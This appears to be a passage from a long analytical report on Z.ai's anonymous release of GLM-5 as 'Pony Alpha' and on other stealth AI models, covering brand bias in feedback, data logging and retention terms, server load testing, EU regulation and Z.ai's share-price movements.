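*The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) gives another reason to expect a small effect on coding. In its four studies, consumers were more willing to use content from their own country's AI if the content was about that country, but had no preference if it was about a foreign country. They seem to have assumed that a domestic model knows more about domestic matters. A program that sorts a list isn't about any country, so this assumption should hardly affect a developer's opinion of it.

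*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) is more favourable to Z.ai's argument. Cheng presented the same model as coming from the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community, and concludes that people judge AI partly by its geopolitical identity. The seminar abstract gives no numbers, so it is unclear how much the stated origin mattered.

Americans' dislike of a rival's technology may have more to do with policy than with quality. In a pilot study for *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage a technology, such as AI or electric vehicles. Support for the most advanced technology was about 3.5 if it was American, 2.9 if it came from a friendly country and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. Because the question was about policy, someone who wanted the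 government to restrict Chinese AI could still think its code works well.

A reputation for quality can matter even when the country isn't an issue. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between two versions of a fictional model, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw energy ratings, those who chose the five-star version gave median scores of 6.00 for satisfaction and 5.33 for quality, while those who chose the three-star version gave 5.33 and 5.00. A famous lab's name might work like the extra stars. However, people picked their own version, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

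Expectations don't always last once people have used a product. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI was helping them with a pointing task when it wasn't. Participants expected to do better, but their ratings after the task were no higher. Most still said they had noticed some help, and they described the task as "smoother" or "faster". This matters for Pony Alpha because most of its published feedback was made up of similar descriptions.

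*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) has the most complete design. In the study, 556 people read pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in English translation and the other by GPT-4, and chose which better matched a given literary style. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels they chose it 47.8% of the time, and with the labels swapped, 61.5%. People therefore chose GPT-4's passage almost 14 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written.

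Haverals and Martin's experiment compares humans with AI, not one lab with another, and the effect it found doesn't always appear. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports no reliable difference in how people rated short stories labelled as human or AI. Haverals and Martin could compare blind, correctly labelled and falsely labelled conditions, while Z.ai had only one, partly blind condition.

Real lab names have had large effects in tests where AI models were the judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's text scored 60% under its true name and 18.48% when researchers labelled it as Gemini's. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a DeepSeek model's agreement with a statement fell from 0.85 to 0 when the researchers attributed the same text to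 a person from China. These results are a poor guide to how developers behave, since the AI judges in Haverals and Martin's experiment reacted about two and a half times as strongly to labels as the people did.

Hiding the names may also leave much of a judge's bias in place. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that eight AI models ranking answers to 200 medical questions favoured their own even when the names were hidden. Showing the names reduced this preference by only about 8%. A judge can evidently like a familiar style without being told where it comes from. Programmers who use Claude every day might likewise prefer code that looks like Claude's, and a codename would not prevent that.

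### Hunter Alpha and the pull of a mystery

Users who don't know who made a model may guess. In March 2026, many people took Hunter Alpha for the unreleased DeepSeek V4 until Xiaomi claimed it. According to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, interest in V4 had been high since DeepSeek's V3 and R1 set off a worldwide fall in technology shares.

The guess was reasonable. OpenRouter gave Hunter Alpha's context window as a million tokens. According to the news report carried by LexisNexis, this and the model's size matched the rumoured specifications of V4, and its style of reasoning was further evidence. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed because the model handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's models and seemed to have a different design.

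Ozkul was right, although the model did have a link to DeepSeek. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* notes that Luo Fuli, who heads Xiaomi's AI team, used to be a researcher at DeepSeek. That might explain some of the resemblance, though this is a guess.

Xiaomi is better known for phones than for language models, but for a week many developers judged its anonymous model as the work of DeepSeek, one of the world's most famous AI labs. This belief may have helped the model, if people overlooked faults in what they thought was DeepSeek V4, or hurt it, if they had hoped for something better. Without ratings from before and after Xiaomi's announcement, it is impossible to say which effect was larger.

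The same thing must have happened to some extent with Pony Alpha. More than half of the guesses in Z.ai's count named Claude, DeepSeek or Grok. Anonymity kept any prejudice against Z.ai out of those users' feedback, but their opinions about Anthropic, DeepSeek or xAI could still influence it.

Hiding a model's name may also affect scores from people who don't guess it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), the same arguments averaged 3.02 with no label, 3.14 with an AI label and 3.90 with a human label. In *Know Your Author*, unlabelled stories also scored lowest, at 4.37, compared with 4.52 for those labelled as AI and 4.72 for those labelled as human. The gap between no label and an AI label could be due to chance in both studies. Still, scores given without a label aren't necessarily unbiased.

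Unlike the missing labels in these experiments, Pony Alpha's anonymity was an attraction, because users could hope they were trying a secret Claude or Grok before anyone else. OpenRouter's praise in the listing would also have raised their expectations, although the word "Alpha" may have made them more forgiving of faults.

Developers were probably also more forgiving because Pony Alpha was free, so a failed attempt wasted only their time. A developer who has to pay for three attempts might compare the model with more expensive ones that succeed on the first try.

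After the launch, Kilo offered GLM-5 for free under its real name, which could have helped separate the effect of the name from that of the price. The model was the same or nearly the same, and many of the users were probably the same people. If they retried failed tasks or switched to other models more often than in the anonymous week, the name might have been the reason. News coverage and the end of the mystery would have complicated the comparison, but it would still be better evidence than any Z.ai has published.

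### Who gave the feedback

GLM-5's later users included programmers like those who had tested Pony Alpha, as well as subscribers to Z.ai's Coding Plan and organisations that downloaded the weights. An organisation running the model on its own machines has to consider how many processors it needs, which Pony Alpha's testers could not assess.

Some testers probably would not have tried the model if they had known it was Chinese. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports that in a 2025 Artificial Analysis survey of more than 1,000 people, 71% of American respondents and 87% of those in the European Union were willing to use Chinese models. More than half of the respondents in both places would do so only if the model ran on infrastructure outside China.

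Pony Alpha's users could not apply that condition because they didn't know who was running the model or where, so the test included sceptics who would have avoided a named model. Including them helps in judging how good the model is, but makes demand harder to predict, because some of them would leave once they learned the maker's name, even if they had liked the code.

Their objection to a Chinese provider is also not necessarily a bias. A maker's name is useful information, partly because testers can use it to decide what to check. CTGT's analysis of Ox Alpha, for example, included its answers to politically sensitive questions. According to The Next Web, the model answered questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan much as an American model would. But it was as restricted as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most censored model CTGT had tested, on Xi Jinping and the legitimacy of China's government. Seven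 topics accounted for nearly all of Ox Alpha's censorship score.

A user who thought Ox Alpha was American would have had little reason to ask about those seven topics. One who asked about Xinjiang, a common test of Chinese models, would have been misled. Pony Alpha may have had similar restrictions, but the published reviews from its anonymous week were almost entirely about code.

### How arena voting compares

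Voting arenas hide the maker's name too, but they control for more. In LMArena, the best-known of them, both models answer the same request, and the site combines visitors' votes into a rating for each model. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a model with rating A beats one with rating B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

A model rated 50 points above GLM-5 should therefore win about 57% of the votes between them.

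The two methods deal with the main sources of bias differently:

| Source of bias | Pony Alpha on OpenRouter | Arena vote |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's name | Hidden, but users had days to investigate | Hidden while the visitor compares the answers |
| Excitement about a mystery | Helped only Pony Alpha | Applies to both models |
| Price | Free, while leading rivals cost money | Free for both |
| Choice of task | Each user's own, usually with no second model to compare | Same request for both |
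| Length of use | Up to several days | Often a single answer |
| Preference for a familiar style | Remains | Remains |

Arena visitors are also less likely to identify a model, because they don't normally see the token counts that davedean used. They can still ask both models who made them, and they sometimes get a correct answer. Companies can enter several private versions of a model and choose among them, which biases the published results in a different way.

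An arena's main weakness is that visitors spend little time on each answer and may prefer the longer or more attractive one without checking it. Voting quickly, they can easily miss the one or two unmet requirements that GLM-5 often left in a project. Someone who used Pony Alpha on a real project for several days was more likely to notice them, but would have had to give another model the same project to know whether it would have done better.

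Z.ai also ran a small controlled test, described in the same paper. Human annotators scored answers to 141 multilingual dialogues from 1 to 10, using fixed criteria and without knowing which model had written each answer. *GLM-5* reports that the new model improved on GLM-4.7 in multilingual dialogue. The test covered conversation, not coding, but it avoided the excitement of trying a free mystery model.

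The arena results are stronger evidence than anything from the anonymous week for Z.ai's claim that developers liked the model "because it worked." Arena voters were not choosing a free model over a paid one, and they had no codename to excite them. Z.ai describes GLM-5 as roughly level overall with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the arena.

### What partial blinding achieved

Z.ai's best reply is that hiding its name from some users was better than hiding it from none. In the invented example, the anonymous test removed 55% of the brand effect, and a launch under Z.ai's name would have removed none of it. The quarter of users who thought the model was Claude would not have held a Chinese origin against it. They may have been biased in its favour, but they could still see whether a program it wrote ran.

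Their guess might also be evidence of quality. If people who knew Claude well spent days with Pony Alpha and still thought Anthropic could have made it, the model can't have been obviously worse than Claude. But Z.ai doesn't say how long these users spent with it, and some may have guessed Claude Sonnet 5 only because they were expecting that model.

Z.ai could not measure the brand effect by comparing ratings from users who made different guesses about the model's identity. Those who guessed Claude may have rated the model highly because of that guess, or guessed Claude because they already liked the model. To tell which, Z.ai would have had to choose at random which users saw its name. It could then have offered both groups the same model at the same price and compared their ratings, without lying to anyone.

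How much the remaining bias matters depends on what Z.ai wants to prove. Z.ai says the reveal ended doubts about whether Chinese models could compete at the frontier. To challenge those doubts, it needs only a reasonable number of capable developers who praised the model without suspecting that it was Chinese. By its own count, about 35% of the guesses named an American lab. But its description of the feedback as a whole as "pure and unbiased" applies to everyone who gave it, including the 45% who had guessed correctly.

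## What the lab learns and what users give up

Whether or not users judged the model fairly, the anonymous week also gave Z.ai a record of their prompts and Pony Alpha's answers, and let it see how its servers handled real demand. Users got a capable coding model for free. OpenRouter's terms for stealth releases treat this as a trade, granting access "in consideration for" those prompts and answers.

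The trade was probably cheap for Z.ai. If the first day's 40 billion tokens were typical, developers used about 200 billion tokens in five days. At GLM-5's launch price for input, developers would have paid $200,000 for them, and serving them presumably cost Z.ai less.

### The logging notices

OpenRouter warned Pony Alpha's users that all prompts and completions (the model's answers) were "logged by the provider and may be used to improve the model". Its earlier notices had differed on who kept a copy. For Quasar Alpha, OpenRouter logged everything so that both it and the lab could see how people used the model and where it fell short. For Optimus Alpha a week later, OpenRouter told users that only the lab kept the logs, which left their code with one company instead of two, though they didn't know which company it was.

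Promises about training have since become stricter. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), the listing for Z.ai's second anonymous model, told users that the provider retained their prompts but did not train on them. The listing for Crouton Alpha is similar, except that the provider "may" retain the prompts.

| Model | Listed | Who keeps the prompts and answers | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | April 2025 | OpenRouter and the lab | To understand use and find weaknesses |
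| Optimus Alpha | April 2025 | The lab | To improve the model |
| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | The provider | May be used to improve the model |
| Ox Alpha | August 2026 | The provider | Not used for training |
| Crouton Alpha | November 2026 | The provider may | Not used for training |

A lab that promises not to train on the logs can still learn from them. For example, its engineers could count how often the model fails to edit a file correctly and write their own exercises to fix the problem, without putting any user's text into the training data. It is less clear whether the terms allow this. Under the September 2026 version, the maker gets a licence to train, evaluate and improve its model only if the listing discloses training. The terms don't specify what a maker may do with prompts it retains under a promise not to train.

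For ordinary models, OpenRouter lets users choose whether it logs their prompts. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that users who opt in also give OpenRouter a broad licence to use the content commercially. With a stealth model, users can opt out only by not using it.

### What coding sessions contain

A benchmark such as SWE-bench gives a model a clearly described problem and scores the final result. A coding agent's session log also contains the steps in between. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The log shows the vague first request, the files the agent opened, the code it wrote, the test error, and the developer's complaint that the checkout page no longer works. A lab can see where the work started to go wrong, which a failed benchmark score doesn't show.

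Users' projects also differ from benchmark tasks. Real code can be old, badly organised and full of undocumented exceptions, and much of it is private, so the model can't have read it in training. Users change their minds halfway through, whereas most benchmark tasks stay fixed.

Failed tool calls may be the most immediately useful part of the logs. A model might call "open_file" when the agent's tool is named "read_file", or leave out a bracket and make the request unreadable. Each coding agent has its own tools and way of describing them. A lab usually tests its model with a few agents, but a gateway brings it traffic from many, including some its engineers have never installed. If calls fail often in one agent and rarely in the others, the fault may be in how the model and that agent work together, and it may be easy to fix.

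Logs can also show where users give up, though only roughly. If a developer asks for the same repair four times and then stops, the model probably failed. A session that stops after one request might mean that the model succeeded, that the developer took a break, or that the developer switched to Claude. OpenRouter could see the switch, but the lab would see only that the requests stopped. Under the September 2026 terms, the lab receives a scrambled identifier with each user's content, so it can link one person's requests without learning who the person is. It isn't certain that Z.ai received such identifiers in February.

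The logs probably overrepresent games and demonstrations compared with ordinary programming, because users were warned about logging. They also contain repeated text, because agents send the same passages many times. If a typical session sent each passage 40 times, 200 billion tokens would contain only about 5 billion tokens of distinct text.

### What five days of data could change

The software around the model would have been the easiest thing for Z.ai to change in five days. Its engineers could have fixed the program that reads tool calls, adjusted the default settings or rewritten any hidden instructions, then checked the effect in the next day's traffic. They could also have compared two late checkpoints and launched the one that drew fewer complaints.

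Changing the model takes longer. Most of the answers in the logs are the model's own, so training on them unfiltered would mainly teach it to do what it already does. The valuable parts are the users' corrections and the tasks the model failed. Someone has to find those, remove passwords and personal details, and discard cases where the user was wrong.

Reinforcement learning also requires the model to attempt a task again and a program to judge the result. A log rarely contains the whole project or a reliable test for the task, so engineers would have to build similar tasks from scratch, which is hard to do in quantity within a week. They would then have to train the model and repeat the earlier tests to check that nothing else had become worse.

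Z.ai is not known to have reported any change to GLM-5 based on the Pony Alpha logs, in its paper or elsewhere. The logs are more likely to have influenced GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released eight weeks after GLM-5, but Z.ai doesn't seem to have confirmed that either.

How far the permission extended is also debatable. The notice allowed Z.ai to improve "the model", and the later terms limit a maker to improving the stealth model that the user tried. GLM-5.1 was the same model with more tuning, so the permission probably covered it. Extending it to a successor trained from a new base would be harder to justify.

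### Why companies test with real traffic

Before a launch, engineers usually send a new service artificial requests to see how many it can handle. They have to guess how long real requests will be, when they will arrive and how the programs sending them will react to failures, so a service can pass the test and still break down once people start using it.

Retries commonly make an overload worse. Suppose an overloaded server rejects half of all requests, and programs retry each rejected request up to three times. For every 100 original requests, the server receives 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5, or about 188. A test script that records each failure without retrying would miss this extra traffic.

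Coding agents cause another problem when they pause. A server can save its calculations for the start of a conversation to avoid repeating them at the next step. But while the agent runs a five-minute test, other users' conversations may fill the memory and force the server to discard the saved work. When the agent returns with 100,000 tokens of code, the server must process all of them again. Artificial requests sent without pauses make the server look faster than it will be in use.

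GLM-5's 256 experts are spread over many processors, and different kinds of text use different experts. If real users send more code in one programming language than the engineers expected, a few processors may be overloaded while the rest wait.

### Z.ai's shortage of computing capacity

Z.ai didn't have enough computing capacity for everyone who wanted GLM-5 in February, so it announced at the launch that it would give Coding Plan subscribers access gradually. Subscribers to Max, the most expensive tier, could use the model immediately, and the others had to wait. GLM-5 also used more of a subscriber's allowance than GLM-4.7 did.

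Pony Alpha may have helped Z.ai plan this rollout by showing how many tokens developers used when the model was free. But Z.ai couldn't have acquired and installed thousands of processors between 6 and 11 February to fix any shortage the test revealed, especially with American export controls limiting its access to Nvidia's best chips.

The anonymous test could also have given Z.ai a misleading estimate of demand. Free access had inflated usage, and a launch under the company's name brings in subscribers who had never heard of Pony Alpha. Z.ai has not published the speed, error rate or peak load from that week, so outsiders can't tell how well its servers handled the traffic.

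### Ox Alpha, August 2026

Z.ai published far more about the load on its second anonymous model, Ox Alpha, which appeared on 20 August 2026 on OpenRouter and through the coding agent OpenCode. The model accepted up to a million tokens of text, images and video. OpenCode offered it free for a week with almost no limit on use, and said the unnamed provider had capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day.

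Z.ai identified the model as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August. Eastmoney's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026) reports that Z.ai said on WeChat it had tested the model anonymously to collect broad, professional feedback from users. Z.ai also said that Chinese chips had handled every request.

This was the first time Z.ai had used a cluster of Chinese chips under heavy traffic, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Pony Alpha must therefore have run on other hardware in February, or on Chinese chips at a much smaller scale. Z.ai needed a lot of traffic to find out whether the cluster worked, which also helps explain why it allowed almost unlimited free use. A modest daily limit would have been enough if it had only wanted comments on the model.

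The main difficulty was memory. Each chip had too little, and moved data in and out too slowly, to handle a context of a million tokens easily, as 龙 reported in *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上*. Z.ai stored the model's numbers in fewer bits, which saves space but loses some precision. It also divided the work among separate groups of chips. One group converted images and video into a form the model could use, another processed the prompts, and a third generated the answers token by token. Engineers could then enlarge whichever group was falling behind. These and other changes tripled the speed of the service on the same hardware.

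Z.ai used more than 100,000 chips but did not name their makers. The Chinese outlet LatePost heard that they may have come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, and Z.ai declined to comment. Z.ai says the cluster's efficiency and cost per token are on a par with those of mainstream Nvidia processors. Nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation without knowing which chips it used and what it paid for them.

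The traffic was enormous. According to 龙, Ox Alpha users got through more than 50 trillion tokens in five days on the two platforms together, or roughly 10 trillion a day. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis wrote of 100 trillion tokens a day running on Chinese chips, but that was the advertised capacity. Average use was about a tenth of that, although the peaks must have been higher.

Developers used 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone by 25 August, twice as many as they used with the next most popular model. That is nearly 4 trillion a day, or almost 100 times Pony Alpha's reported first-day total. Yicai Global notes that such figures don't include the number of users or how often the model succeeded.

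The trial was still affordable. All About Industries' *Zhipu is running a new AI model* lists GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens, so 50 trillion input tokens would come to $7.5 million. Z.ai's actual cost depends on the chips, the electricity and how much repeated text the servers could avoid reprocessing.

Z.ai also got free evaluations of uneven quality. Davis, who later helped identify Ox Alpha, first ran it on ten tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. It scored above 80%, compared with 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). Davis warned that ten tasks were too few to rely on. On the full benchmark, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at its medium setting.

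Other users tried the model on their own work. On Mastodon, hrbrmstr (2026) described adding it to a process that reviews a daily report and adjusts database queries. The model "did fine" but was weaker than other leading models at SQL, the language of those queries. A lab can act on a specific comment like this more easily than on general praise.

### Union Alpha, September 2026

Another anonymous model, Union Alpha, had speed problems as soon as it appeared on 16 September. OpenRouter recommended it for research, coding and agentic work. It accepted text and images and had a context window of about 262,000 tokens, a quarter of Ox Alpha's. Wallstreetcn's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*, a copy of AI前线's report, quotes a user who found it extremely slow even with this smaller window.

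Union Alpha was most likely slow because more people wanted to use it than its servers could handle. At the time of the report, developers had used just over 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of what Ox Alpha processed in a day. If that was enough to slow Union Alpha down, its maker had set aside far less capacity than Z.ai had. But a model can also be slow because it is large or writes long reasoning before it answers, and one user's complaint isn't enough to tell which of these was the cause.

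The service worked for some users. Mike Gannotti and colleagues reported no errors while running 157 tests on Union Alpha. The model passed 136 of them, one fewer than a Qwen model running on their own hardware, and did worst at writing code.

When the report appeared, the maker had not identified itself or explained why it was testing the model anonymously. Users could only guess whether the slowness was a fault the maker was trying to find, a sign that it had underestimated demand, or how the model would perform after launch.

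### What users could not find out

Pony Alpha's users knew that someone was keeping their prompts, but not who, in which country or for how long. They learned the company's name within a week, but they couldn't tell from it where the logs were, because an AI company can rent servers abroad. The notice also set no date for deleting the logs.

Users couldn't take their data back after the reveal. Under the September 2026 terms, they give OpenRouter a permanent, irrevocable licence to their content, and OpenRouter doesn't delete activity logs on request. It does let users block providers that store prompts or may train on them. If those settings worked the same way in February, they should have blocked Pony Alpha for anyone who had switched them on.

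OpenRouter's terms forbid model makers from trying to identify users from their content or from the scrambled identifiers. The rule does less to protect confidential information in that content. A source code file may contain a company's name, a customer's address or a working password, and the maker receives the whole file.

The maker's identity can have legal consequences too. During the Ox Alpha trial, SiliconANGLE pointed out that if the model was Z.ai's, companies were sending code to a business on the US Entity List. The same was true of Pony Alpha. American export rules can cover software and technical information as well as chips, so a company that sent controlled code might have needed a licence without knowing it. Most ordinary code would not need one, but a company can't check without knowing who will receive its code.

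A known provider may also keep data. In August 2026 Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data storage to use its most capable models, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers who disliked Anthropic's rule at least knew what it was and whom to complain to.

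Providers also may not follow their published policies. Researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and fake keys to an Amazon cloud account. If someone tried to use a key, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked. At least three providers showed signs of a leak, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

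In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to a particular model). It made some of these removals only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems and notified customers who might have been affected. It could also notify users of a stealth model, but they would learn that their code had leaked from a company they couldn't identify.

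Users of Pony Alpha also had no safety documentation. The software company DataRobot's *AI Policy* links to its named suppliers' technical descriptions, copyright policies, training data summaries and safety documents. A developer using Pony Alpha could not look up whether its maker had tested how easily a malicious web page could trick the model, which matters when an agent can delete files or send messages.

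Ox Alpha appeared while Z.ai was holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for further safety evaluation. The two decisions are fairly easy to reconcile, because Z.ai could switch off Ox Alpha at any time but could not recall weights once it had published them. Still, users could not know what evaluation Ox Alpha had been through.

### The claim that Ox Alpha kept nothing

Users can misunderstand a data notice even when it is displayed. During the Ox Alpha trial, a French-language video told viewers that the model came with "zero data retention". Le Recul's *Une IA anonyme a récolté le code de milliers de développeurs* checked this against OpenRouter's page and found that the provider kept the prompts. Le Recul thinks people had confused a promise not to train on data with a promise not to keep it. Even if the provider never trains on the data it keeps, the data can leak, or a court can order the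 company to hand it over.

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenCode advertised zero retention for people who used Ox Alpha through its own service. The video was wrong about OpenRouter, but it may have been repeating OpenCode's promise. Z.ai might have handled traffic from the two services differently, or one of the descriptions might have been inaccurate. Users could not ask the provider which explanation was correct.

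Le Recul found a second conflict, between Ox Alpha's listing and the general terms it referred to. The listing ruled out training, but the 6 July version of the terms allowed OpenRouter to share and license users' content for training and improvement. OpenRouter changed the terms on 14 September, less than three weeks after the reveal, so that a maker may train on users' content only if the model's listing discloses it. This resolves the conflict in users' favour, although OpenRouter isn't known to have made the change because of Ox Alpha.

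### Did users agree to it?

The best defence of the Pony Alpha test is that OpenRouter displayed the warning on the model's page and nobody had to use the model. Developers had hundreds of alternatives, some of them free. Many understood the trade. In the same post, hrbrmstr mentioned that Ox Alpha's providers "do collect all the session content", but used the model anyway. Someone building a Minecraft clone for fun loses almost nothing by giving away the prompts.

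The defence is weaker for people who work with other people's information. A developer can decide to share a hobby project but normally cannot make that decision for an employer or a client. OpenRouter's terms require developers to guarantee that they have every permission needed to submit the material. The terms also ban submitting health, financial and other sensitive data. It is hard to see how a client could give a developer meaningful permission to send code to a company that neither of them can name.

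Some users may never have seen the warning on OpenRouter's page, because they chose the model from a menu in a coding agent. Customers may also have little recourse against OpenRouter if a model provider's terms turn out to be false, because OpenRouter's terms for businesses exclude liability for errors or misrepresentations in providers' terms.

### European rules

European data-protection law requires a business to have a contract with a named processor, a company that handles personal data on its behalf, and to assess where the data goes. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* concludes that a business can do neither when the provider is anonymous. These rules apply only to personal data, so a developer could still test Pony Alpha on an invented company's website. But business code often comes with customer records, email addresses or logs that contain names.

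The EU's AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Pony Alpha appeared after the duties took effect but before the Commission could impose fines, and Ox Alpha appeared 18 days after the Commission gained that power.

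The Act excuses makers of open-weight models from the first two duties unless the model poses what it calls systemic risk. It presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ calculations in training. A common estimate multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six, which for GLM-5's main training run gives

6 × 40 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴

GLM-5 was therefore probably below the threshold, though later stages of training would add to the total. But Pony Alpha could not have qualified for the exemption during its anonymous week, because its weights were not yet public.

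The duties applied to Pony Alpha only if Z.ai had placed it on the European market. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and a lab could argue that a five-day preview was a test of this kind. However, the Act counts a model supplied free of charge in the course of business as on the market, and OpenRouter had recommended Pony Alpha for "real-world use". A maker could pass technical information to developers through OpenRouter without giving its name, but would find it difficult to publish a summary of its training data and remain anonymous.

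## Publicity, the share price and the choice of what to reveal

Labs usually say they test models anonymously to get honest feedback or to see how their servers cope. They say less about how the mystery attracts publicity, or how anonymity lets them see how people receive a model before deciding whether to claim it. For Z.ai, which had been listed in Hong Kong for only a month, publicity could also affect the share price. Its shares more than doubled in the week it revealed that Pony Alpha was GLM-5.

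### Two rounds of coverage

A stealth release can get news coverage twice, while a model launched under its maker's name usually gets it once. During the anonymous period, people write about who made the model, and every clue or wrong guess gives them something new to report without an announcement from the lab. When the lab comes forward, that is news too, and reporters can write about the anonymous release as well as the benchmark scores.

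GLM-5 got publicity both while it was anonymous and when it was named. Kilo promoted the mystery, then identified the model in a post claiming that "Reddit has been losing its mind" over it. The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* has a section called "The Pony Alpha Saga", which opens by calling the backstory "too good to skip".

Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, encouraged the speculation by posting that GLM was coming soon. The *Securities Times*, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that investors took the post as a hint (*模型强应用多 港股人工智能企业受追捧*, 2026). An analyst told the paper that Z.ai had kept a low profile before its listing and served mainly governments and companies.

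Z.ai had a good reason to want programmers' attention. According to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), revenue from its open platform, where developers pay by use, rose from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million a year later, or from 15% of the company's revenue to 87%. Pony Alpha can't have caused more than a small part of that growth, since Z.ai released three flagship models in those six months of 2026.

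Z.ai has advertised the popularity of its anonymous models. It told investors in an announcement that Ox Alpha had set OpenRouter's record for tokens used in a day. However, it is not known to have said that it ran the Pony Alpha test for publicity.

A guessing game can also publicise the wrong company, as when many people took Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha for a DeepSeek model.

### The shares from 6 to 13 February

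OpenRouter listed Pony Alpha on a Friday, so Monday 9 February was the first full day on which investors in Hong Kong could react.

| Date | Z.ai's shares | News |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 6 Feb | Closed at about HK$208 (estimate) | Pony Alpha appears |
| Mon 9 Feb | Up more than 40% at one point, 36% on the day | Rumours about GLM-5; JPMorgan report on Z.ai |
| Tue 10 Feb | Up as much as 24%; about 60% over two days | Unnamed insiders identify the model |
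| Wed 11 Feb | Closed at about HK$312 (estimate) | GLM-5 launched in the evening |
| Thu 12 Feb | Up as much as 42%, closed up 29% at HK$402 | Z.ai confirms the link; other AI shares rise |
| Fri 13 Feb | Up as much as 22%, to a record HK$492 | Reports of progress towards a Shanghai listing |

The two estimates come from published percentages. Lv reported Thursday's closing price and the 29% gain, which put Wednesday's close at about HK$312. The *Securities Times* reported a gain of nearly 50% over the three trading days before Thursday, which puts the previous Friday's close at about HK$208. The shares must have fallen on Wednesday, because they had been up about 60% by Tuesday.

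Reports differ on the week's gain. Bloomberg's *Zhipu's 120% surge in HK highlights China's new AI market favorites* (2026) put it at around 120% on Friday afternoon, while Deep News' *AI Firm's Stock Soars 138% in Five Days, A-Share Listing Advances* (2026) reported more than 138% by the close. A rise from HK$208 to HK$492 would be about 137%, so the higher figure fits the other reports better. Bloomberg may have used a different starting price.

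### How much of the rise came from Pony Alpha?

At the time, Wallstreetcn's *Another shift in the programming AI landscape?* attributed the 60% share price gain over two days to speculation that Pony Alpha was GLM-5. The *Securities Times* also traced the start of the rally to rumours of the new model.

But JPMorgan published its first report on Z.ai and its rival MiniMax on 9 February, according to Futunn, and recommended both. Its target price for Z.ai was HK$400, almost twice Friday's share price. Stock News' *JPMorgan Champions AI Leaders* attributed Tuesday's gains to this report without invoking Pony Alpha. MiniMax, which had no part in the anonymous test, rose as much as 11% that day.

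MiniMax is a useful comparison because it was also a newly listed Chinese AI company that interested many of the same investors. It gained about 40% over the week, while the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong, hardly moved. If general enthusiasm for new AI companies also added 40% to Z.ai's shares, something particular to Z.ai added another 80 to 100 percentage points.

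That remainder reflects much more than the anonymous test. Z.ai also launched GLM-5, raised the price of its Coding Plan by 30% and took a step towards a second listing in Shanghai. Bloomberg also mentioned thin trading, which makes prices move further when many people want to buy. AI shares rose together on Thursday. Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS up 40%, MINIMAX-WP up 25%, the chip sector also soared!* (2026) reported that the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX was also up 25%.

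Thursday's rise probably owed little to the solution of the mystery, since investors already had a good idea of the answer. Wallstreetcn cited OpenRouter data showing that more than 91% of users thought Pony Alpha was GLM-5. Suppose investors were equally sure, and that this belief alone had caused the 60% rise. Certainty would then have been worth 60 ÷ 0.91, or about 66%, and confirmation should have raised the price by only another 4%:

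1.66 ÷ 1.60 ≈ 1.04

The result depends heavily on the 91%, which conflicts with Z.ai's count of about 45%. At 45%, the same calculation gives a rise of 46%. But investors were probably much closer to certain by Thursday, because they had read the insiders' account and seen GLM-5 launch.

Z.ai's shares also jumped after the later release of GLM-5.2, closing up 32.8% on 15 June, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026). That rise too has another possible explanation, because the US government had just ordered American companies to suspend their top models overseas.

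The rumour most likely caused a good part of Monday's gain and some of Tuesday's. The company's value passed HK$150 billion on Tuesday, up 60%, or about HK$56 billion ($7 billion), from the previous Friday. That increase was roughly equal to Z.ai's entire value when it listed, so even a fraction of it was a lot of money.

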